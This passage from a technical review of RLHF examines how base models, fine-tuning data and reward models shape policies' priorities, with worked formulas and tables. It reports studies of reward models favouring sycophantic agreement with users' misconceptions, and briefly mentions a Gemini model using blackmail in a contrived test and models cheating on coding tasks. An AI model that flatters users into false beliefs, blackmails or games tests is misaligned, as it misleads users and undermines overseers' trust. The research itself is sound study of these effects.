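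The paper also finds a striking gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. But that group's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which could also preserve its priorities. The result shows that a large dataset doesn't guarantee convergence, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary reward model would retain after training on that many comparisons.

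The paper's own runs are similarly limited because they used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Training every parameter might remove more of the base model's influence.

Reward models can inherit from post-training as well as pretraining. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built reward models on successive versions of AI2's Tulu 3 8B, using the same mixture of preference data. On safety questions, the best reward model built on the supervised fine-tuned version was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the version after DPO and 86.4% for the final version. The Tulu models' own safety scores fell over the same stages. To find out what a reward model inherited, an analyst should therefore test the exact version it started from, not just another model in the same family.

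### What one-word answers leave open

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one-word answers. Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, using an algorithm that swaps one token at a time, and found broadly similar patterns. But their two- and three-token searches used a single Gemma-based reward model, so they couldn't show whether reward models built on Llama and Gemma score longer answers differently.

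One-word answers may also exaggerate the inheritance. Preference data consists mostly of full replies, so it gives a reward model little information about how "Freedom" should score as a complete answer, and the base model's tendencies can affect the score more. The data may override those tendencies more thoroughly for accuracy and warmth in full replies, which annotators compare routinely, but nobody seems to have measured this. The analyst can start with the two public reward models that ranked "love" and "freedom" differently, because they share a developer and preference data. Running the same conjoint design on both models and their base models would show whether the reward models' trade-off ratios differ in the same direction as those of their bases.

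The effect on policies is also unmeasured, because neither paper trains a policy with any of these reward models. The follow-up paper infers that the differences will reach policies because reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards high-scoring answers. That is plausible, but Christian and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how a reward model's tendencies interact with the starting model and the KL penalty.

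The formula for the optimal policy predicts that a priority from pretraining can reach the policy through both the reference model and the reward model. If both models started from Gemma, both would push the policy towards communion. The matching regulariser of Xiao and colleagues would block only the route through the reference model, since the policy would still reproduce any preferences that the reward model inherited.

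### When the policy and the reward model share a base

Inherited weights can confound comparisons between a policy and its reward model. Suppose a shared base model has weights of 0.4 on accuracy and 1.2 on warmth, and the policy's reference model keeps them. Suppose also that the preference data contains little information about either attribute, so the reward model ends up with weights of 0.5 and 1.5. The reference model and the reward model then have the same ratio of accuracy weight to warmth weight, one third. The policy will also have this ratio at every β, even one so large that the reward had almost no effect, so the match would not be evidence that the reward model shaped the policy.

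NVIDIA's Nemotron policy and reward model have exactly this problem, because they share a base.

Subtracting the reference weights from the policy's weights shows whether reinforcement learning had an effect, but not whether the reward model learned its weights from annotators or inherited them from its own pretraining. In the example, the policy's weights would rise by 0.25 and 0.75 at β = 2, and by almost nothing at a very large β. The task-by-task regression can't distinguish the two sources either, because the reference and reward weights are proportional.

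A second reward model isn't an independent check on the policy's answers if it has the same base as the first. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), reward models that shared a pretraining seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a pretraining run, agreed with each other substantially more than those with different seeds. When one reward model was used to pick the highest-scoring answer from several candidates, others with the same seed also overestimated how good it was, while those with a different seed gave it lower scores.

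The source of the test drafts can also bias the results. Malik and colleagues scored answers from eight language models to 977 prompts and found that reward models slightly favoured text from their own base model or its relatives. If the analyst uses Llama to write the warm drafts and people to write the cold ones, a Llama-based reward model may appear to reward warmth. One writer, preferably a person or a model unrelated to those being compared, should write the drafts for every level of an attribute.

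### A crossed design

To separate the effect of shared pretraining from that of the reward, the experimenter has to vary the base models of the policy and the reward model independently. The smallest such experiment pairs two starting policies with two reward models, each pair with one model from each family, for four training runs. The table shows the warmth weight the formula predicts for each run at β = 0.5, using invented weights for the reference and reward models.

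| Policy starts from | Reward model's base | Reference weight | Reward weight | Predicted policy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Llama | Gemma | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemma | Llama | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 1.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

An experimenter with only the two matched pairs would see the policy's warmth weight rise from 1.4 to 3.2 as the reward model's weight rises from 0.5 to 1.0. The two mixed pairs let the experimenter divide that increase of 1.8 into two parts. Changing only the policy's starting model adds 0.8, and changing only the reward model adds 1.0.

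If reinforcement learning had no effect, both Llama policies would stay at 0.4 and both Gemma policies at 1.2. The matched pairs would still appear to agree, because the warmer policy would have the warmer reward model. The mixed pairs would show that changing the reward model makes no difference.

The design only works if the two reward models differ only in their base, so the experimenter should train both on the same comparisons with the same settings. The experimenter should also put their scores on a common scale, for example by dividing each reward model's scores by the standard deviation of its margins on a fixed set of answer pairs. Otherwise, larger scores would have the same effect as a smaller β, and the reward model that produced them would seem to influence every attribute more strongly. Llama and Gemma divide text into different tokens, so the training software has to pass the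 policy's answers to the reward model as plain text.

This version shows how much of the policy's weight depends on the reward model's base, but it can't measure the annotators' influence because all four runs use the same preference dataset. To measure that influence, the experimenter can add a second dataset whose annotators put more value on warmth, and train both reward models again on it. This doubles the number of policies to eight. If the reward models' weight on warmth changes with the dataset and hardly varies with the base, inheritance is a minor concern for warmth.

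If each policy weight has a standard error of 0.10, the average effect of changing the reward model also has a standard error of 0.10, so sampling error would not obscure an effect of 1.0. This standard error covers only the noise in measuring finished models. Two training runs with the same settings can also produce different policy weights, so each combination needs at least two runs.

The formula has no interaction term, so it also predicts that the two effects add up. In the table, switching to the Gemma-based reward model adds 1.0 whichever model the policy started from. With an interaction, the switch would have a larger effect for one starting model than for the other.

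### Reward models from a different lineage

Malik and colleagues ran half of such a crossing, training one model with many reward models, and measured benchmark scores instead of attribute weights. They used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, the supervised fine-tuned version, with 17 reward models. The policy's average score on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills was 54.1 before training. Training with any of nine reasonably good reward models from the Tulu lineage, whose training data included Tulu's own preference mixture, raised it to between 59.5 and 60.7. Training with any of three reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4.

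The clearest comparison holds the preference data, learning rate and number of passes over the data constant. The policy reached 56.4 with a Llama-based reward model, and 59.5 and 60.3 with two Tulu-based ones.

The Llama-based reward models had the highest scores of the 17 on RewardBench 2. They also did better when Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers per question with the same Tulu model and kept the one with the highest reward. Yet they were less effective for training that model, and lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not remove the gap. Lineage wasn't the only factor. Two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO, reached 57.0 and 58.5.

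These results can't show whether a matching lineage helps or whether reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct train any policy poorly. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself with both kinds of reward model would help separate these explanations, but that experiment is missing. Differences in pretraining can't explain the gap, because Tulu 3 8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both descend from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that share Tulu's tokenizer, since others are harder to use in PPO, so reward models built on an unrelated base model remain untested.

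These results are a reason to expect that a reward model's effect on a policy's attribute weights depends on whether the two models share a lineage. If a reward model from another lineage moves the policy less, the policy's weights will stay closer to the reference model's than β alone predicts. An analyst who compared only pairs from different lineages might then conclude that rewards generally have no effect on policies' weights, while one who compared only pairs from the same lineage might overestimate the effect.

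## How far preference training changes a policy's weights

Two teams tracked how policies' priorities changed from checkpoint to checkpoint during preference training, which benchmark scores like those of Malik and colleagues don't show. Murthy and colleagues fitted weights to the remarks that policies chose to make about a friend's cake, and Bhatia and colleagues classified the stances that policies took on political questions. In both studies, much of the pattern of weights or stances present at the start of preference training remained at the end.

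### A model of polite remarks

Murthy and colleagues took their task and their model from a study of human politeness by Yoon and colleagues (2020). In 13 short stories, someone asks for an opinion on a cake, a poem or a presentation. The prompt gives the speaker's true opinion in stars, and the eight possible remarks are four descriptive words and their negations, such as "not amazing". The model gives the probability of remark u when the true opinion is s:

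P(u | s) ∝ exp( α × [ ω_inf U_inf(u, s) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u) ] ).

The informational utility U_inf is the logarithm of the probability that a listener assigns to the true number of stars after hearing the remark. The social utility U_soc is the number of stars the listener would expect, assuming that people like to hear high ratings. The presentational utility U_pre is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers φ from the remark, where φ is the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to convey, from 0 (only kind) to 1 (only informative). The three ω weights sum to one, and α sets how strongly the speaker favors remarks with higher utility. An attribute weight in log-odds is therefore α times ω, and dividing one ω by another gives a trade-off ratio.

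Suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "not good" gives one star a probability of 50% and expects 1.8 stars on average. A listener who hears "amazing" gives one star 1% and expects 4.8. If α is 2, ω_inf is 0.5, ω_soc is 0.3 and the two remarks present the speaker equally well, the log-odds of "not good" over "amazing" are

2 × [ 0.5 × log(0.50/0.01) − 0.3 × 3.0 ] = 2 × (1.96 − 0.90) ≈ 2.1,

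so a policy that had only these two remarks would pick "not good" 89% of the time. Swapping the informational and social weights would reduce this to 34%.

Policies may also interpret the words differently. Murthy and colleagues therefore asked each policy, in a separate question, whether a speaker whose opinion of the cake was a given star rating thought it was "amazing", "not good" and so on. They asked this 52 times for each pairing of a remark and a rating. Like the belief question of Yamin and colleagues, this helps avoid mistaking a different understanding of the facts for a different priority.

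They then estimated the parameters by Bayesian inference. Starting from a uniform prior, the probability of a set of parameters Θ is proportional to the probability that the model gives to all the policy's choices:

P(Θ | choices) ∝ Π P(u | s; Θ)^n(u,s),

where n(u,s) is the number of times the policy chose remark u at rating s, and the product runs over all remarks and ratings. The researchers averaged the policy's choice rates over stories and names and multiplied them by 104, so a rate of 0.323 for "not good" became 34 choices. The fit treats these as independent choices although they come from only 13 stories, which probably makes the reported intervals too narrow.

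The fitted parameters change when a model's behaviour changes. When Murthy and colleagues told commercial models to be informative rather than kind, ω_inf rose, and when they told them to make someone feel good, φ fell sharply. On held-out answers from those models, the mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn parameters. The fit is rough, but the method can detect change, so a lack of sensitivity doesn't explain why a parameter stays the same during training.

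### Eight training runs

The training experiment tested every combination of two starting models, two preference datasets and two algorithms. The models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were already instruction-tuned. The UltraFeedback dataset contains machine-made ratings of qualities such as truthfulness and instruction following, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains human comparisons that emphasise helpfulness and harmlessness. Each run began with one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's preferred answers, followed by one pass of DPO or PPO. Murthy and colleagues fitted the attribute weights at evenly spaced checkpoints during the DPO or PPO pass.

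The policies' attribute weights shifted most in the first quarter of preference training. By the end, the Qwen policies still had a higher informational weight and a lower presentational weight than the Llama policies in every combination of dataset and algorithm, and generally a somewhat lower social weight. As expected, UltraFeedback led to a higher informational weight and HH-RLHF to a higher social weight, most clearly with DPO.

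All four PPO runs used ArmoRM as the reward model, so differences in the reward model can't explain the effect of the dataset in those runs. Changing the dataset changed the prompts used in PPO and the answers used for supervised fine-tuning, and so the reference model. The dataset also supplied the comparisons, but only in the DPO runs. The similarity between the PPO and DPO results is weak evidence that the algorithm doesn't matter because, as Murthy and colleagues point out, ArmoRM's training data included parts of both datasets.

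The PPO runs used a KL coefficient of 0.001. At the optimum, the policy's weights would therefore equal the reference weights plus a thousand times ArmoRM's weights. Since the three ω weights express only proportions, they should have ended up almost the same for all four policies. The projected balance φ roughly followed this pattern, approaching about 0.7 in all four PPO runs, whereas with DPO it approached 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama. The ω weights did not converge. Training may have stopped well short of the optimum, or had little effect on prompts as unusual as these stories, or ArmoRM's scores may hardly depend on which remark the policy picks.

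Fitting ArmoRM on the same stories would help decide between these explanations, but Murthy and colleagues report no such fit. The fit would take little computation. ArmoRM would score the eight remarks for each story and rating, a softmax would turn the scores into choice rates, and the same Bayesian fit would give ArmoRM's own ω weights. The word meanings could come from the language model that ArmoRM was built on.

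### Stances on political questions

Bhatia and colleagues followed four pretrained-only models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. A policy writes five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or is neutral. The classifications look reliable, because two of the researchers checked 100 of them and found 92% agreement, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers.

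The "drift" of a stance is the change in its average probability over a training stage. The table shows the drifts in support and opposition during preference training on UltraFeedback. The probabilities of support, opposition and neutrality sum to one, so the drift in neutrality is the negative of the sum of the other two. SimPO is a method related to DPO, but its objective has no reference model and instead includes a fixed margin by which the preferred answer should score higher than the other.

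| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | support | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Abortion | oppose | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | support | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Immigration | oppose | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate action | support | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Climate action | oppose | −0.01 | 0.10 | −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal or absent, but some are larger than that. If support rose by 0.27 on every question, the log-odds of a supportive answer would rise by at least 1.1 from any starting point. For comparison, training at β = 2 changed the accuracy weight by 1.0 in the accuracy and warmth example. The PPO drift of 0.20 on climate action also exceeds the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that Bhatia and colleagues report for supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 3B on one dataset. They treat that smaller rise as evidence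 that fine-tuning shapes values.

For a rare stance, a small drift in probability can also be a large change in log-odds. The paper's other measure, drift time, is the share of training that passes before a stance gets close to its highest or lowest level. It was mostly between 0.14 and 0.42, so the changes came early, as they did for Murthy and colleagues, but drift time doesn't measure how large they were.

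Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, shifted stances on immigration more than any UltraFeedback run. It raised Llama 3 3B's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. However, its learning rate was 40 times PPO's and twice DPO's, and it used about 256,000 examples, compared with about 61,000 preference pairs. These settings are typical, so the comparison is informative about ordinary practice, but it doesn't show that preference training is inherently weaker.

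Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) found a similar pattern in much larger models. It compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning, with versions given only SFT after pretraining. The two versions of each model scored similarly on alignment dilemmas, refusals, unsafe answers, cheating on coding tasks and a sample of 50,000 user prompts.

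In Google DeepMind's post, the researchers caution against extending this result to other model families or future versions of Gemini. Two models can also have similar scores but different attribute weights, and the post doesn't show how strongly Gemini's rewards favoured the behaviours the researchers tested. One commenter suggests that the company's safety training by reinforcement learning may just be ineffective, which the scores can't rule out.

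### Pretraining or supervised fine-tuning

What a policy keeps from its reference model may come from pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. Google DeepMind credits both stages together, and its comparison omits the scores for pretrained-only models that would separate their effects. Bhatia and colleagues study only the stages after pretraining. Murthy and colleagues attribute the lasting differences to the base models and their pretraining data, but the models they started with had already been post-trained by their developers.

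In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model to choose an allocation, either directly or after asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the normalised difference between the two answers and runs from −1 to 1. It resembles the weight on an attribute that should not affect the choice.

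Each model then has a list of 32 scores. Itzhak and colleagues tested whether these lists are more alike when models share pretraining or when they share instruction data. They used the silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 when the groups overlap. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Pretraining clearly mattered more, but the pretraining groups still overlapped a lot. On average, models from different groups were only 12% further apart than models from the same group.

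OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so "pretraining" here includes architecture as well as training text. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned, which makes architecture a less likely explanation. They did not test any stage of preference training.

The pretrained models' scores alone would not have revealed this influence. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03 before fine-tuning. After each developer's own fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most OLMo-based models stayed negative and most T5-based models stayed positive. An analyst who subtracted the pretrained model's weights from the reference model's would have attributed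 the whole difference to fine-tuning. A crossed experiment is needed to show that the same data can bring out opposite tendencies in different pretrained models.

For political stances, the fine-tuning data seems to matter more. Fine-tuning on WildChat made both Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B more neutral on immigration, while Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written instructions, made both more supportive. These shifts match the stances in the datasets, since 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples checked, 62% were refusals.

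The two results are compatible if fine-tuning sets the priorities that its example answers show, and pretraining sets the others. An example answer that declines to discuss immigration teaches a model directly to be neutral about it, whereas few instruction datasets would teach a model how much an irrelevant number should affect its answers. By the same reasoning, a reference model's weight on warmth would come mostly from fine-tuning, since every example reply has a tone, and its weight on the price of a flight would come mostly from pretraining. This explanation is a guess based on two studies of different models and behaviours.

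Even a weight that comes from supervised fine-tuning may originate in a reward, because other language models now write many of the example answers. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) examines three unusual traits of Gemini: expressing distress when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and using blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the data for Olmo 3, AI2's open model, and varied only which model had written the answers. The doubts about the date and the blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers or answers from two other companies' models.

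The fine-tuning answers can pass on an earlier model's traits, including any it acquired through reinforcement learning. If the earlier model had learned to favour warmth from its own reward model, the new policy could have a residual weight on warmth that comes from that reward model rather than the one used in its own training. Expressions of distress, however, hardly depended on the source of the answers. Gemini showed more of them than Olmo after training on the same data, which points to a difference from pretraining.

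Deleting data was a poor way to find the source of a trait. When the researchers replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's on the 7% of prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date, the date confusion went away. It stayed when they instead deleted those prompts and kept Gemini's answers on the rest. An analyst who only deleted data to test where a weight came from could wrongly rule out the fine-tuning data.

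### Whether the preference data carried a signal

The policies may have drifted little during preference training even though they followed the reward. If the preferred and rejected answers express the same stance, they give a reward model no training signal to put weight on stance. The formula then predicts that the policy keeps the reference model's stance. Bhatia and colleagues favour this explanation, since the two answers in most UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs hardly differ in stance.

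To test this explanation, they built preference data with a sharp contrast. For 9,453 prompts, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting answer was always preferred in one version of the dataset, and the opposing answer in the other. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed in Llama 3 3B after fine-tuning on WildChat.

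| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | support | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Immigration | oppose | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Abortion | support | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Abortion | oppose | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | support | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Climate action | oppose | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

The explanation is well supported for DPO, which barely changed the policy's stances on UltraFeedback but changed them drastically when the data contained a clear signal. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the policy already holds and only partly instils others. They cite the 0.46 for immigration, which their text labels as support but their full table shows is opposition. The abortion result contradicts their conclusion as a general rule, because opposition rose by 0.90 and so must have gone from at most 10% to at least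 90%.

SimPO fits their description better, since it raised support on all three topics and hardly raised opposition. Its objective contains no reference model, so something else, such as a low learning rate, must have kept the policy near its starting point.

With PPO, a clear contrast made little difference. Support for immigration didn't change when the data favoured it, and fell by only 0.02 when the data favoured opposition. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty. In a sweep over β on three topics, the policy's stances stayed nearly constant with a large β and drifted more with a smaller one, as the formula predicts.

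The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because PPO had a large effect on policies fine-tuned on Alpaca instead. When the data favoured opposition, support for immigration fell by 0.35 and opposition rose by 0.37, more than the 0.26 shift under DPO from the same starting point. The paper prints identical drifts for Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B on every topic, so at least one table must be wrong. But even if the figures are right for only one model, PPO can reverse a stance at the paper's standard settings.

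The difference may come from what the policies wrote during training. PPO learns only from the policy's own answers. The WildChat policy was mostly neutral, often because it refused to take a position, so it rarely gave an opposing answer that the reward model could score highly. The Alpaca policy took sides more often. If this is right, the same reward can have a large or a negligible effect depending on the earlier supervised fine-tuning.

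Differences between the algorithms are also hard to interpret because Bhatia and colleagues used a learning rate for DPO that was 20 times as high as for PPO and SimPO. Murthy and colleagues used the same rate for DPO and PPO and found few differences between them. The two studies also used different tasks and data, so the learning rate may not be the reason their results differ. Still, a fair comparison would need each algorithm to move the policy equally far by a neutral measure, such as the KL divergence from the reference model.

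At the DPO optimum, a smaller β moves the policy further from the reference model, because the change in log-odds equals the reward margin divided by β. Bhatia and colleagues state the opposite in *Value Drifts* and write that their sweep confirms it.

The statement could still describe a short training run. At the start of DPO, the gradient with respect to the difference in log-odds is β/2, so the first gradients are five times as large at β = 0.5 as at β = 0.1. But common optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients and cancel most of this effect, so it is at least as likely that the wording reversed the direction. An analyst who needs the direction of β's effect should rely on the formula for long runs and measure it for short ones.

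β also determines how small a reward difference can be and still noticeably change the policy. The PPO runs of Bhatia and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.05. If their reward model scored a supportive answer 0.1 points above an otherwise identical neutral one, the optimal policy's log-odds of the supportive answer would rise by 2.0. A small difference in the preference data therefore can't explain an unchanged policy unless training also stopped well short of the optimum.

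The most direct check is to have the reward model score the synthetic pairs. Bhatia and colleagues trained reward models for their PPO runs but don't report these scores. If the score margins between supporting and opposing answers were near zero, the reward model had failed to learn the contrast, so PPO could not have taught it to the policy. If the margins were large, the reward model had learned the contrast but PPO failed to transfer it to the policy, and better preference data alone would not have helped.

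## Studies that set a policy against the reward it was trained on

Studies that measure both a reward and a policy have mostly examined one attribute at a time, usually sycophancy or toxicity. They test whether the policy moved in the direction that increases the reward. This is easier to test than whether the policy trades off attributes against each other at the same rate as the reward.

### Sycophancy in rewards and in policies

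Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, come close to giving both models the same items. They took factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and added a user's mistaken belief to each, for instance as a tentative guess at the answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

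They then applied best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This changes none of the policy's parameters, but it favours high-reward answers much as reinforcement learning does. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts where the average scores favoured agreement and less common on the others. Some of this follows from the method, because a reward model that scores agreement higher will tend to pick agreeing answers. But the test does show that the reward model's preference, first seen in answers written to order, also held for answers that a different model wrote.

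A PPO-trained version of the policy was also more sycophantic than the instruction-tuned version. Shapira and colleagues report sycophancy as one rate over all prompts, so the result doesn't show whether the policy changed most where the reward favoured agreement. The overall rise is slightly surprising because average scores favoured correction on most prompts.

Their theory offers one possible explanation, which is that average scores can point the wrong way. With β as the KL coefficient (Shapira and colleagues use its inverse), the optimal policy satisfies

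change in log-odds of agreeing = log m_agree − log m_correct,

where m is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers of each kind. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Correcting answers then score 0.7 higher on average. At β = 2, training lowers the log-odds of agreeing by 0.20. At β = 1 it raises them by 0.07, and at β = 0.5 by 1.7, because the rare high score increasingly dominates the average.

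Every pair of answers in this example still fits the formula for the optimal policy, so the task-by-task regression remains reliable. But an analyst who counts sycophantic replies in free text could find a policy moving against the reward model's average preference and wrongly conclude that the policy's choices did not depend on the reward.

A similar problem arises between annotators and the reward model. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the annotators' choices, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers has the same sign as the annotators' average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is badly wrong. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09. The reward model would slightly favour correction on average,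 although annotators leaned towards agreement in most pairs.

### The reward model behind Claude 2

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, could test the reward model used to train Claude 2. Outside researchers rarely get to test a commercial assistant's reward model.

The study first examined what annotators preferred. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, and a logistic regression predicted the annotators' choices from these features. This resembles a conjoint analysis, except that nobody varied the features at random. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (roughly 72%). A single feature changed the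 probability that annotators preferred an answer by up to about 6 percentage points, or about 0.24 in log-odds from an even split. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also made annotators more likely to prefer an answer.

These weights describe the annotators' choices. The reward model's weights may differ, because two equally accurate predictors can rely on different features and because the Claude 2 reward model also learned from AI judgements about harmlessness. To find the reward model's own weights, the researchers would have had to fit the same features to the difference between its scores for the two responses in each pair.

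For each of 266 misconceptions, the reward model scored three replies to a user who stated the misconception and asked for a comment: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply that argued convincingly for the misconception. The sycophantic reply outscored the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually outscored the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it lost 45% of the time.

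The 95% is a poor estimate of the weight the reward model gives to sycophancy. People wrote the bare corrections, while each sycophantic reply was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 samples, so the replies differed in detail and polish as well as in agreement with the user. Explained corrections did much better, which suggests that detail accounts for a good part of the 95%.

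The same reward model had different effects on different policies. Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness. As the number of answers grew, the policy became less likely to change its answer to suit the user's suggestion or to repeat a user's false claim about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the policy repeated such false claims more often and tailored its feedback more to the user's tastes.

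So the same reward model shifted one behaviour in opposite directions in the two experiments. The experiments started from different policies, and reinforcement learning used its own mix of prompts, so the reward model scored different answers. In Shapira and colleagues' theory, the direction of change depends on the starting policy's answers, because m_agree and m_correct are averages over them.

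Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, which Sharma and colleagues take as a sign that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning also contributed. They add that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out. Another of their tests supports the view that the penalty was weak. They instructed a policy to be sycophantic and had it write 4,096 answers about each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, a selector that always picks a truthful answer if there is one still chose a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because the policy had written nothing truthful. The Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, it scored a sycophantic answer highest although a truthful one was available.

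The same reward model selected less sycophantic answers when Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before the conversation. Its weight on agreement therefore depends on the context, so a conjoint design should give the reward model the same context it had when scoring answers during the policy's training.

Earlier work had questioned whether rewards were the main source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues, which found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. In the 2026 paper's own tests of 13 open checkpoints, every base model deferred to a claim in the prompt, but the tendency to abandon an answer when the user objected arose mainly in post-training. A single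 weight on sycophancy would therefore combine two behaviours with different origins.

### Whether a policy ranks answers as its reward does

A broader comparison measures how often the policy gives the preferred answer in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) states its claim in its title. But an analyst should work out how the optimal policy would rank the two answers before blaming the training algorithm for a wrong ranking.

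The optimal policy ranks the preferred answer above the rejected one only if the reward margin divided by β is larger than the reference model's log-probability gap in favor of the rejected answer. Suppose the preferred answer is longer, and the reference model's log-probability for it is 30 lower than for the rejected answer. With a reward margin of 2.0 and β = 0.1, the reward adds 20, so the preferred answer's log-probability under the optimal policy is still 10 lower. At β = 0.05, the reward adds 40, which makes it 10 higher.

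A fairer test therefore computes the optimal policy's ranking for each pair and counts how often the actual policy matches it. A mismatch means that training has departed from the theoretical optimum. If the two policies agree with each other but not with the annotators, the cause lies in the reference model, the reward model or β.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. When researchers know the reward a policy was trained on, they can check the inferred reward against it.

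Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this for toxicity:

1. They used a toxicity classifier as the true reward, so that less toxic text scored higher.
2. With this reward, they applied PPO to two small Pythia models of 70 million and 410 million parameters, which had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.
3. They paired non-toxic outputs from the trained policy with toxic outputs from the model before PPO.
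4. They froze the language model and fitted a linear layer on top of its internal features, so that the non-toxic text in each pair would score higher by a set margin. Pairs scored in the wrong order received an extra penalty.
5. They trained new policies with the inferred reward and compared their toxicity with that of the original policies.

The inferred rewards classified toxic text fairly well. The accuracies in the paper's main text are 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, but the error rates in its appendix imply about 75% and 85% on the test sentences. These figures measure agreement with the dataset's toxicity labels. The larger model's inferred reward agreed with the true reward on only 72.0% of test sentences.

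The 72.0% agreement should be compared with a baseline. In one unsuccessful run, PPO had hardly reduced toxicity, and the reward inferred from it classified every sentence as non-toxic. It still agreed with the true reward 64.2% of the time, because the true reward classified that share of the sentences as non-toxic. This baseline is slightly too high for the larger model's inferred reward, which classified most sentences as toxic. Random labels with the same share of toxic sentences would have agreed with the true reward only about 47% of the time, so the inference did recover some of the reward, though far from all of it.

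In about half of the disagreements, the inferred reward matched the dataset's label and the true reward didn't. These cases are errors in reconstructing the reward, although they would be improvements in a toxicity filter.

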